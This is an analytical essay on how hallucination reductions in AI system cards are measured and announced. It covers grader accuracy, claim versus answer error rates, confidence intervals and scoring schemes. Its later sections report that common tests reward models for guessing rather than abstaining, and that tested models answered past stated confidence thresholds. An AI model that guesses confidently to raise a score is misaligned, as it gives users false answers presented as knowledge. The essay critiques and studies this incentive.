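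Figures also change. An American employee could put up to $23,500 into a 401(k) retirement account in 2025 and up to $24,500 in 2026. Suppose a user asked about "this year's limit" in 2025 and the company replays the conversation in May 2026. The old figure fits the date of the question, but a grader that searches the web at the time of the test will probably favour the new one, which the newer model is more likely to give. The newer model could therefore gain points because its training ended later.

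The announced reduction in errors can depend heavily on how the tester counts unsettled claims. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 claims from each of two models. It finds 40 of the old model's claims and 20 of the new model's clearly false, and 60 unsettled for each. If the tester counts unsettled claims as correct or excludes them, errors fall by 50%. If the tester counts them as errors, the total falls from 100 to 80, a reduction of only 20%. OpenAI's descriptions of its grader include no rule for unsettled claims.

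### How well graders agree with experts

Researchers test a grader by having experts judge some of the same claims. They often report the result as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Language models grade claims well when they only need to compare them with a supplied text. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT‑4.1 judged whether references supported clinical claims, and three senior medical experts judged 200 of the same claim-reference pairs. The kappa between GPT‑4.1 and the experts' majority verdict was 0.79. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used a jury of ten language models to decide whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. On one set of summaries, the jury agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician.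 The margins of error overlap, so the jury may be no better than a single physician, but it was probably not much worse.

Even when reviewers agree with most of a scorer's verdicts, its "incorrect" verdicts may be poorly tested. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists reviewed a scoring program with fixed rules and agreed with 93.1% of its verdicts on cancer treatment decisions. They agreed with every "incorrect" verdict they saw, but they saw only nine, so the true agreement rate for such verdicts could plausibly be as low as about 72%.

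Language models agree less with human judges on harder material. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotech students and two language models judged 100 outputs about biomedical claims, chosen to include many difficult cases. One of the models had very low agreement with both students on the verdicts. The literature review in *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It also describes a study in which the best of five model graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Those ratings covered more than factual accuracy, so they are indirect evidence about judging claims.

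In law, how well model graders agree with experts depends on the model and on what is being judged. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared ten model graders with licensed Korean lawyers on 44 problems, and the strong models agreed with the lawyers much better than the weak ones did. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 appeal cases. Their scores correlated with the model grader's at 0.77 for verdict consistency but only 0.45 for factual consistency, the study's closest measure to hallucination.

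Models that grade legal answers can also be too lenient or too strict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT‑4o graded language models' papers for a Polish qualifying exam. It gave them higher marks than the official committee did and overlooked many legal weaknesses that the committee found. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), by contrast, the model grader was stricter than human graders, partly because it rejected correct answers that lacked detail.

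Experts often disagree with each other too. *NewsBench* (2026) had experts check claims in AI-written news reports, and their agreement was only 0.39 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and it isn't clear how many governments would have to say so for this to be true. When experts disagree this much, a grader can't agree closely with all of them.

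OpenAI reports no comparison with experts in the hallucination section of its May card. Elsewhere in that card, it notes that GPT‑4o's ratings in its bias test were shown to be consistent with people's, so it evidently considers such checks worth mentioning. In December, OpenAI disclosed grader mistakes in two other tests, one of jailbreaks and one of images about self-harm, so the hallucination grader probably makes mistakes too.

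### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Two numbers describe a grader that sorts claims into true and false. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that it marks false. Specificity is the share of true claims that it passes, so a specificity of 97% means false alarms on 3% of true claims. With both numbers, one can work back from the observed error rate to the true one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

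This formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen devised it for estimating how common a condition is from imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as graders. (They estimate the share of correct answers rather than errors, so sensitivity and specificity swap places in their paper.)

A hypothetical grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The old model makes 10,000 claims, of which 400 are false. The grader catches 320 of these and wrongly rejects 288 of the 9,600 true claims, so it reports 608 errors, or 6.08%. The new model makes 200 false claims in 10,000. The grader catches 160 and wrongly rejects 294 true ones, so it reports 454 errors, or 4.54%. The true error rate falls by half, from 4% to 2%, but the measured rate falls by only 25%. Applying the formula to the old model's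 6.08% gives (0.0608 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0308 / 0.77 = 4%, which is its true error rate.

False alarms therefore make real progress look smaller. Missed errors don't change the relative reduction if the grader misses the same share for both models. With no false alarms and a sensitivity of 80%, the observed rate falls from 3.2% to 1.6%, which is a 50% reduction.

Comparing two models' observed error rates can mislead if the grader's sensitivity differs between them. Suppose there are no false alarms and both models have a true error rate of 4%. The grader catches 80% of the old model's errors but only 60% of the new model's, which are more plausible. The observed rate falls from 3.2% to 2.4%, and the company reports a 25% reduction even though the true rate hasn't changed. If the same drop in sensitivity affected the 52.5% reduction that OpenAI announced in May, the true reduction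 would be about 37%. There is no evidence of such a drop, but it can't be ruled out without checking the grader on both models.

*Beyond Case Law* gives enough detail to apply the formula to real legal answers. The grader marked 37.9% of GPT‑4o's answers incorrect, while the human raters, two of the paper's authors who had the official answers, found 28.0% incorrect. The grader caught 97% of the wrong answers but also rejected 15% of the right ones. Those error rates are tolerable when the model is wrong 28% of the time. If the same grader judged claims with a true error rate of 4%, it would report about 18%, and if the true rate halved to 2%, the reported rate would fall by only 9% in relative terms.

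The correction depends on estimates of the grader's accuracy, which Lee and colleagues get by comparing its verdicts with human ones on a calibration sample. In one of their examples, about 200 human-checked cases give a model's accuracy to within a range of ten percentage points, which is far too wide when the error rate is 4%. With 3% false alarms and the 80% sensitivity of the first example, checking 200 true claims would leave a margin of about three points either side of a corrected rate of 2%. Checking 5,000 would reduce this to about 0.6 points. When two models are compared, the absolute reduction in error rate is easier to recover. If the grader is equally accurate on both models, the false alarms largely cancel when one observed rate is subtracted from the other, and dividing the difference of 1.54 points by 0.77 gives the true 2 points.

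*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a deployed assistant that handles transactions, where the model grader caught only about one in five of the kinds of failure that people found. When such a grader finds no errors, the true error rate could be zero or substantial. No formula can correct the grader's result in that case, so only human checks can show which is true.

### Graders from the same family

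OpenAI doesn't say whether its grader is one of its own models, though it probably is. A grader trained on some of the same data as the model it judges may have learned the same errors, and it may also be more likely to accept claims written in that model's style. Web access should help the grader catch shared errors, at least when it searches and reads the results carefully.

OpenAI compares its models with each other, so a general bias towards OpenAI's models would affect both models' scores. It would distort the measured reduction in hallucination mainly if the grader resembled the new model more than the old one. That could happen if OpenAI built the grader from its latest model or trained the new model to satisfy a similar grader.

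*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested two graders, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Mistral, on answers that a Gemma model and a Qwen model gave to exam questions. The measure of grader quality was sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. In biology, the Gemma grader scored 0.18 on the Gemma model's answers and 0.53 on the Qwen model's.

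Like the Gemma grader, the Mistral grader had more trouble with the Gemma model's answers, scoring 0.09 and 0.38, so those answers were probably harder to judge. In mathematics, the Gemma grader did almost equally well on both models. The experiment is weak evidence for a family effect but good evidence that a grader's accuracy can depend heavily on which model's answers it judges. Fiedler also shows that, in one of the two subjects, correcting both models with the same accuracy figures produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

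### What blind expert samples can and can't fix

In principle, the grader's model family doesn't seem to matter if experts measure how often the grader errs, because even a biased grader is useful if one knows the size of its bias for each model. The experts would check a random sample of claims without knowing the grader's verdicts or which model wrote the answers.

The human audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) is a reasonable template. Annotators judged 300 claims, at most one per response, without seeing the automatic labels, and they could answer that they couldn't tell from the evidence. The sample included both claims the automatic grader had accepted and claims it had rejected. Experts who review only the rejected claims can find false alarms, but not the errors the grader missed.

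Experts have to check many claims to find the errors a grader misses. In the example with 400 false claims in 10,000, the grader passes 9,392 claims, and only 80 of those are false. Experts who checked 1,000 of the passed claims at random would find about eight or nine errors, and they would have to do this for both models. A similar problem arises in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same point. The paper measured the model's accuracy on 164 pairs, none of which came from two human reviewers, and then corrected results for 65,704 pairs that did include such cases. It calls the assumption that the accuracy carries over "plausible but untested". A company that checks its grader only on the old model's answers makes a similar assumption when it uses the grader on the new model's answers.

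The experts may also be wrong. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of those claims were unsupported by design, so calling every claim unsupported would have scored about 80%. These reports were long and technical, and checking one claim can take hours, so experts would probably do better on a short answer about ibuprofen.

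The specialists did much better as auditors. An AI checker that disagrees with the current verdict has to submit evidence, and the expert decides which side has the stronger case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of that gain came from the AI checkers, which became more capable each round. Experts who have read a checker's argument are also no longer blind, and a fluent but mistaken argument could persuade them. Huang and colleagues had the experts record their own verdicts before the auditing began, which preserves an independent measurement and still allows later corrections. A company could do the same with a few thousand medical, legal and financial claims from each model, and publish the grader's sensitivity and specificity alongside the reduction.

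## How counts become a percentage reduction

The grader's verdicts give three measures of error for each model:

claim error rate = false claims / claims checked

answer error rate = answers with at least one false claim / all answers

false claims per answer = false claims / all answers

The number of false claims per answer equals the claim error rate multiplied by the average number of claims per answer. A company can report the change in each measure as an absolute reduction (old rate − new rate) or as a relative reduction (that difference divided by the old rate).

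The same improvement can be reported in six ways, because there are three measures and two kinds of reduction. The six figures can all be correct and still differ widely.

### The rates behind the 52.5%

A relative reduction of 52.5% fits an unreliable model as well as a reliable one:

| | Old claim error rate | New claim error rate | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Claims read per false claim avoided |
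|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable models | 20% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 10.5 points | About 10 |
| Reliable models | 2% | 0.95% | 52.5% | 1.05 points | About 95 |

The new model still gets nearly one claim in ten wrong in the top row, but fewer than one in a hundred in the bottom row. At the top-row rate, a patient would be unwise to act on the model's answers without checking them. The May announcement of GPT‑5.5 Instant gives neither the old rate nor the new one. The system card shows the results in a chart but doesn't state the rates in its text.

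OpenAI's announcement says the new model "produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims", which taken literally describes a number of claims, not a rate. The number and the rate would fall by different percentages if the two models wrote answers of different lengths. If the new model made 20% fewer claims in total, a 52.5% fall in the number of false claims would be only a 41% fall in the claim error rate. OpenAI calls the new model's answers "tighter", but on the HealthBench health test they were about 11% longer than the old model's, so it isn't clear whether the fall in the rate would be larger or smaller than 52.5%. The system card reports percentages of claims and of answers, so the 52.5% is probably a fall in the claim error rate.

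In December 2025, OpenAI did publish the rates behind GPT‑5.2 Thinking's 31% reduction with search. The share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, an absolute reduction of 2.7 percentage points, or one fewer faulty answer in every 37. Error-free answers became 3% more common. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that answers with errors were "30%rel less common", where "rel" presumably stands for relative, but in the system card of the same day it described the model as "on par with (or slightly better) than its predecessors" on factual accuracy. Both descriptions are defensible, but they would give readers quite different impressions.

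### Counting claims and counting answers

Most answers contain many claims, so the answer error rate is usually much higher than the claim error rate. If each of an answer's m claims has the same chance p of being false, and the errors are independent of each other, then

answer error rate = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With 20 claims per answer and 2% of claims false, 33% of answers contain an error. Halving the claim error rate to 1% brings the answer error rate down to 18%, which is a relative reduction of 45%, not 50%. The gap grows when errors are more common:

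| Claim error rate, old and new | Answer error rate with 20 claims, old and new | Relative reduction in claims | Relative reduction in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 3.9% to 2.0% | 50% | 49% |
| 2% to 1% | 33% to 18% | 50% | 45% |
| 10% to 5% | 88% to 64% | 50% | 27% |
| 20% to 10% | 99% to 88% | 50% | 11% |

In the last row, the new model makes half as many mistakes, but nearly all of its answers contain at least one. This matters for OpenAI's hallucination tests because the company deliberately chose prompts on which its models tend to fail.

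Real errors aren't independent. A model that starts from the wrong tax year will get several later figures wrong too. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 claims in 100 answers are false. If the errors fall independently, about 33 answers contain at least one. If they come in groups of four, each in a different answer, only 10 answers do, and removing half of the groups halves both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with an error. The percentage reductions in these two rates can therefore be the same or different, depending on how the errors are grouped.

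OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a much larger improvement per claim than per answer. It compares GPT‑5.5, the longer-reasoning relative of GPT‑5.5 Instant, with GPT‑5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The new model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to the new model making more claims per answer.

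In a hypothetical example, the old model makes 20 claims per answer and gets 5% of them wrong, so 64% of its answers contain an error. The new model gets 3.85% wrong, a relative reduction of 23%, but it makes 25 claims per answer, so 62.5% of its answers still contain an error. The number of false claims per answer falls only from 1 to 0.96. A user who needs every statement in an answer to be right gains very little, although someone who wants as many true statements as possible gains a good deal.

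OpenAI's phrase "23% more likely to be factually correct" is also hard to take literally. If 90% of the old model's claims were correct, even a perfect successor would be only 11% more likely to be correct. A 23% rise is possible only if the old model got at least 19% of its claims wrong. That could be true on such difficult conversations, but I guess that OpenAI meant 23% fewer false claims.

Measuring by answer can also show a larger improvement than measuring by claim. OpenAI's system card for GPT‑5, from August 2025, compared gpt‑5‑main with the older GPT‑4o. False claims fell from 12.9% of all claims to 9.6%, a relative reduction of 26%. Answers with at least one major error fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, a relative reduction of 44%. The new model also made fewer claims per answer, so its false claims per answer fell by somewhat more than a third. The drop in claims per answer explains part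 of the gap between 26% and 44%. Error severity probably explains more of it, because the claim measure included minor errors and the answer measure did not.

### Which older model to compare with

A relative reduction also depends on the old model's rate, so a predecessor with a high rate makes a new model look better. The GPT‑5.2 Thinking results seem to be an example. According to Lyubimova's article about OpenAI's system card on the website Aigazine, 0.8% of the model's claims were false, compared with 1.5% for GPT‑5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT‑5 Thinking. The reduction is 47% from GPT‑5.1 but 27% from GPT‑5.

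GPT‑5.1 had apparently got worse on this test, and more than half of its successor's improvement consisted of winning back lost ground. The same thing happens with answers that contain a major error. Lyubimova gives 5.8% for GPT‑5.2, 8.8% for GPT‑5.1 and 7.3% for GPT‑5, which makes the reduction 34% from one predecessor and 21% from the other. (These figures need some caution. OpenAI's own announcement implies 6.1% for GPT‑5.2 where Lyubimova has 5.8%, and it isn't clear why.)

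Comparing a new model with its immediate predecessor is reasonable, because most users are switching from that model. But a company that always does this can announce a large improvement after every bad release. Including a fixed older model in the same chart would show when an improvement mostly reflects a bad predecessor.

### Why the reductions don't multiply

Multiplying the announced reductions together does not reliably show how much ChatGPT's errors in sensitive domains fell overall. A 26.8% cut in March would leave 73.2% of the errors, a 52.5% cut in May would leave 47.5% of those, and a 68% cut in August would leave 32% of what remained. The product is 11%, which would imply an 89% reduction in five months.

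The arithmetic would be valid if every step used the same measure, prompts, settings and grader, and if each new model became the next baseline. In Lyubimova's figures, the claim error rate rose by 36% from GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.1 and then fell by 47% to GPT‑5.2. Multiplying the two ratios, 1.5/1.1 and 0.8/1.5, gives 0.73, which matches the overall 27% reduction. Using only the 47% fall would give the wrong total, so a chain of announcements has to include the increases, which companies rarely announce.

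The 2026 figures do not meet most of these conditions, because OpenAI changed the measure and never named the March baseline. The product also depends on the search setting, and would change to 12% if the chain started with the 19.7% cut that OpenAI reported without web search.

The hallucination tests may also have changed between cards, as some of OpenAI's other safety tests apparently did. In the May card, GPT‑5.5 Instant failed on 17.3% of the prompts in a test of hateful content. The August card lists that model's later updates separately and gives the original a failure rate of zero. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the failure rate of GPT‑5.3 Instant rose from 7.6% to 18.4%. Presumably the prompts or graders changed, not the models. If hallucination scores shift this much between cards, a chain of reductions would mix real progress with changes in the test.

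The only sound way to find the total improvement is to run the first and last models on the same test. OpenAI included GPT‑5.3 Instant in the August card's disallowed content and health tables, so it can evidently still run that model. But the card's text compares the hallucination rates only with GPT‑5.5 Instant's.

### When every error counts the same

None of the three measures distinguishes a wrong dose from a misspelt drug company. Suppose two models each give 1,000 medical answers, with at most one error per answer:

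| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 90 | 30 | −67% |
| Dangerous errors | 10 | 20 | +100% |
| All errors, counted equally | 100 | 50 | −50% |
| Total if a dangerous error counts 5 times | 140 | 130 | −7% |
| Total if a dangerous error counts 20 times | 290 | 430 | +48% |

The company could announce that errors had halved while dangerous ones had doubled. Weighting errors by severity deals with this, but somebody has to choose the weights. In this example, the new model is better overall only if a dangerous error counts less than six times as much as a minor one. Few doctors would consider six high enough for a potentially fatal overdose, but it might be about right for a mistake that leads to an unnecessary appointment.

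Severity also depends on the reader. The false statement that paracetamol never affects warfarin is harmless to most people but risky for someone who takes both every day, and a grader who sees only the claim can't tell who asked. A tenant who is given the wrong filing deadline can lose their home. The wrong name for the judge in an old case probably changes nothing, unless a lawyer copies it into a brief.

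Publishing separate counts for each level of severity avoids the need to agree on weights. In 2025 OpenAI separated major errors from others, but the hallucination sections of the May and August cards no longer do so. In the April card, OpenAI used a finer scale, from 0 to 4, to grade the misbehaviour of its programming agents. GPT‑5.5 was slightly worse than GPT‑5.4 overall, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity, and the rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models. Users would learn much more from a similar breakdown of medical, legal and financial errors than from a single percentage.

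### How much could be chance

A tester who repeated the whole exercise would get slightly different numbers, because a model may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, and another set of equally suitable prompts would include different pitfalls. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for analysing such tests, notes that one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

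Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to measure this uncertainty. Evan Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. The aim is to estimate the model's score on that whole collection. For an error rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is

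standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. Over many repetitions of the test, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Suppose the answer error rate on a 1,000-prompt test falls from 20% to 9.5%, the same 52.5% reduction as before. The old rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points and the new one about 1.8. For two separate samples, the margin of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. The absolute reduction is therefore 10.5 points with a margin of 3.1, so it could plausibly be between 7.4 and 13.6 points.

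But the two models answered the same prompts, and a tester can use this. Some prompts are hard for every model, so a sample with too many of them raises both error rates without changing the difference much. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt and working out the standard error from those differences. The full results of the example might look like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
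|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 775 | 25 |
| Old model wrong | 130 | 70 |

The 845 prompts on which the models got the same result don't show which is better. The comparison depends on the other 155, of which the new model did better on 130 and worse on 25. Pairing the results by prompt gives the absolute reduction a margin of error of 2.4 points instead of 3.1. To get the same precision from separate sets of prompts, the tester would need about 1,700 for each model. Pairing only requires the tester to record each model's result on each prompt.

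OpenAI already does this in another part of the May card. For disallowed content, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which looks only at the prompts on which two models got different results and asks how surprising the split would be if each were a coin toss. The results are a useful warning about relative changes. On hateful content, the failure rate rose from 9.6% for GPT‑5.3 Instant to 17.3% for GPT‑5.5 Instant. That is a relative increase of 80%, yet it was not statistically significant. A change that sounds enormous as a percentage can rest on a handful of prompts. (It doesn't follow that the models were equally good, only that the test was too small to tell.)

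Testers can reduce the noise further by having each model answer every prompt several times. In Miller's illustration, where questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right, a second answer cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four answers cut it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against making the model less random just to get a steadier score, since this changes the behaviour being tested.

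It also helps to compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this in a different kind of test, using two samples from the same model as a case with no true effect. If a hallucination test showed a 15% reduction between two runs of GPT‑5.3 Instant, a 20% reduction in its successor would be weak evidence of improvement.

### Claims from the same answer

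The formula for the standard error assumes independent observations, and claims from one answer are not independent. A test with 10,000 claims from 500 answers contains less information than 10,000 claims from 10,000 answers would. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of claims, m is the number per answer, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between claims in the same answer. If ρ is 0, a false claim doesn't make the other claims in its answer any more or less likely to be false, so all 10,000 claims count as independent observations. If ρ is 1, the claims in an answer are all true or all false, so there are only 500 independent observations, one per answer.

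With 20 claims per answer and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 10,000 claims give as much information as about 2,080 independent ones. For a claim error rate of 4%, the margin of error grows from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points.

The correction can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points, about three times as large, when allowing for shared passages. By the formula, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE‑H, a reading test with just over three questions per passage, the standard error grew by only 10%.

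Calculating ρ for OpenAI's hallucination tests requires the verdicts on individual claims, which only OpenAI has. ρ is probably not close to zero, because answers on obscure topics tend to contain several errors at once. Testers can avoid estimating ρ by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole prompts, each with all its claims from both models, and measuring how much the reduction varies between samples.

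Published margins of error often seem to be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that a 2026 paper by Messing found the standard errors in typical language-model tests to be 40 to 60% too small. The correct margins would then be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### An interval for the reduction itself

What companies announce is a relative reduction, which comes from dividing one uncertain rate by another. The usual method is to find an interval for the logarithm of the ratio and then convert it back. If the two models answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error is approximately

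standard error of ln(new rate / old rate) = √((1 − old rate) / old errors + (1 − new rate) / new errors)

where "old errors" and "new errors" are the numbers of errors found. When errors are rare, the counts of errors determine the precision almost entirely, and a large number of prompts doesn't help if few of them produce a mistake.

In the example with 200 errors against 95, the standard error is 0.116. The measured ratio is 0.475, but the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.38 and 0.60, which is a reduction of between 40% and 62%. The table applies the method to several invented tests, and a company could announce a 52.5% reduction after any of them.

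| Test | Errors, old and new | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, unpaired | 200 and 95 | 40% to 62% |
| 1,000 answers, paired as above | 200 and 95 | 43% to 60% |
| 2,000 answers to easier prompts, unpaired | 40 and 19 | 18% to 72% |
| 10,000 claims, treated as independent | 400 and 190 | 44% to 60% |
| The same claims, 20 per answer with ρ = 0.2 | 400 and 190 | 31% to 67% |

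A test of ordinary size is not precise enough to justify the decimal in "52.5%". At the error rates in the top row, a margin of error of half a percentage point would take almost 300,000 prompts, even with pairing.

In the example with dangerous errors, the count doubled from 10 to 20 in 1,000 answers, but the unpaired interval runs from a 6% fall to more than a fourfold rise. The test was large enough to justify an announcement about all errors but too small to show whether dangerous errors, which matter most to patients, had increased.

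OpenAI gives no interval for the reductions in the March and May announcements. The text of the May card reports "significant improvements" on all three prompt sets without naming a statistical test. In August, OpenAI called GPT‑5.6 Sol's reductions of roughly 60% "statistically significant". That rules out chance as the whole explanation, but the interval around 60% could still be 55% to 65% or 20% to 80%. The August card does not describe GPT‑5.6 Luna's reductions as statistically significant, and they were about half as large on two of the three sets.

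In the December 2025 card, OpenAI does describe 95% intervals for its tests of dangerous capabilities, which it calculates by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. It warns that these intervals can be too narrow because they capture the variation between attempts at the same problem but not all of the variation between problems. A hallucination interval calculated this way would have the same weakness.

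Choosing which result to announce adds more bias. The May card describes three prompt sets and two error rates, which makes six relative reductions, and the announcement quotes two. OpenAI acknowledges that the gains were largest in the domains "where accuracy matters most", and it put that figure first. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, because chance error helps make it the largest. The bias is small if the test was large and the six results really do differ, but the announcement doesn't include enough information to check either condition.

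Even a narrow confidence interval accounts only for random variation. It doesn't account for errors the grader may have missed, and it applies only to prompts like those in the test, which OpenAI selected for their difficulty.

### Errors too rare to count

The most serious errors may be too rare for a test to find, so a count of zero doesn't show that the model never makes them. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, known as the rule of three. A hundred answers without such an error are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

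To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 cases with no errors. If it finds one error, it needs about 470,000 cases, and if it finds two, about 630,000.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, made a claim of this kind about its software, which summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company after an investigation concluded that its accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces paid no fine, but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would disclose what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor assess the product's performance.

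Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement, which, according to the company, did not mention the safety of its products.

By the rule of three, the company would need 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support the advertised rate. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking them all would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. An automatic grader would be faster, but if it caught only 80% of severe errors, the company would need 375,000 summaries without a confirmed error. The number rises further because summaries from the same few hospitals share templates and note-taking habits, so they aren't fully independent.

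The unit matters just as much, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 claims can mean far more errors than a rate of 1 in 100,000 summaries. If each summary contains 20 claims and no summary has more than one severe error, the claim-based rate means one severe error in every 5,000 summaries. A hospital that produces 500 summaries a day would see one about every ten days, instead of one every 200 days. This is a good reason to require a definition of the unit alongside the rate.

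Showing that a new model has reduced such rare errors is harder still. Suppose the true rate fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would need to check nearly five million cases from each model.

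## Declining to answer, shorter answers and omissions

A company can cut its model's false claims by getting it to answer less often, without adding to the model's knowledge. Suppose model A answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 40. Model B makes two-thirds fewer errors, but it also gives users 20 fewer right answers.

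| | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers / all questions) | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Error rate over all questions | 30% | 10% | −67% |
| Error rate over attempted questions | 30% | 16.7% | −44% |

B may be able to answer as many questions correctly as A. If A had withheld 40 of its answers, 20 right and 20 wrong, its results would match B's. Choosing which answers to withhold takes some skill, because 40 picked at random would include about 28 right and 12 wrong.

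OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports a similar result for two of the company's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4‑mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt‑5‑thinking‑mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The error rate over all questions fell by 65%, while the error rate over attempted questions fell by a little over a quarter, from 76% to 54%. The 65% fall doesn't mean that the newer model knew more, but most people would still be better off with it, because o4‑mini gave about three wrong answers for every right one.

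Abstentions should also lower the answer error rate in OpenAI's hallucination tests, since a reply that states no facts can't contain a false one. The claim error rate may not fall, because abstaining removes true claims as well as false ones. It falls only if the model declines questions on which a higher than average share of its claims would have been false.

### Why most tests reward guessing

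In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests push models towards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while an abstention scores 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small p is.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a change that makes a model say "I don't know" more often when it lacks the answer can look like a decline in performance. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change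 how the main tests are scored. They doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would outweigh the rest.

### The confidence threshold

Their proposal is to choose a threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

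This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold, assuming that its confidence is accurate. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, which is a misprint.)

The two invented models would get these total scores on their 100 questions:

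| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | −40 |

A is better than B when errors do little harm, but worse when they do a lot. They tie at 50% because half of the 40 answers that B withheld would have been right. At 90%, both would have done better by declining every question.

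The table assumes that neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes, although stating the threshold is meant to let a model adjust. A pub quiz calls for less caution than a question about a drug dose, and a model that could follow any stated threshold would suit both.

### Whether models follow the threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT‑5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*. They asked whether the new scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree.

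Under ordinary scoring, the remedy lowered GPT‑5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a threshold of 50%, the remedy raised GPT‑5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern. All four also declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the remedy, each scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

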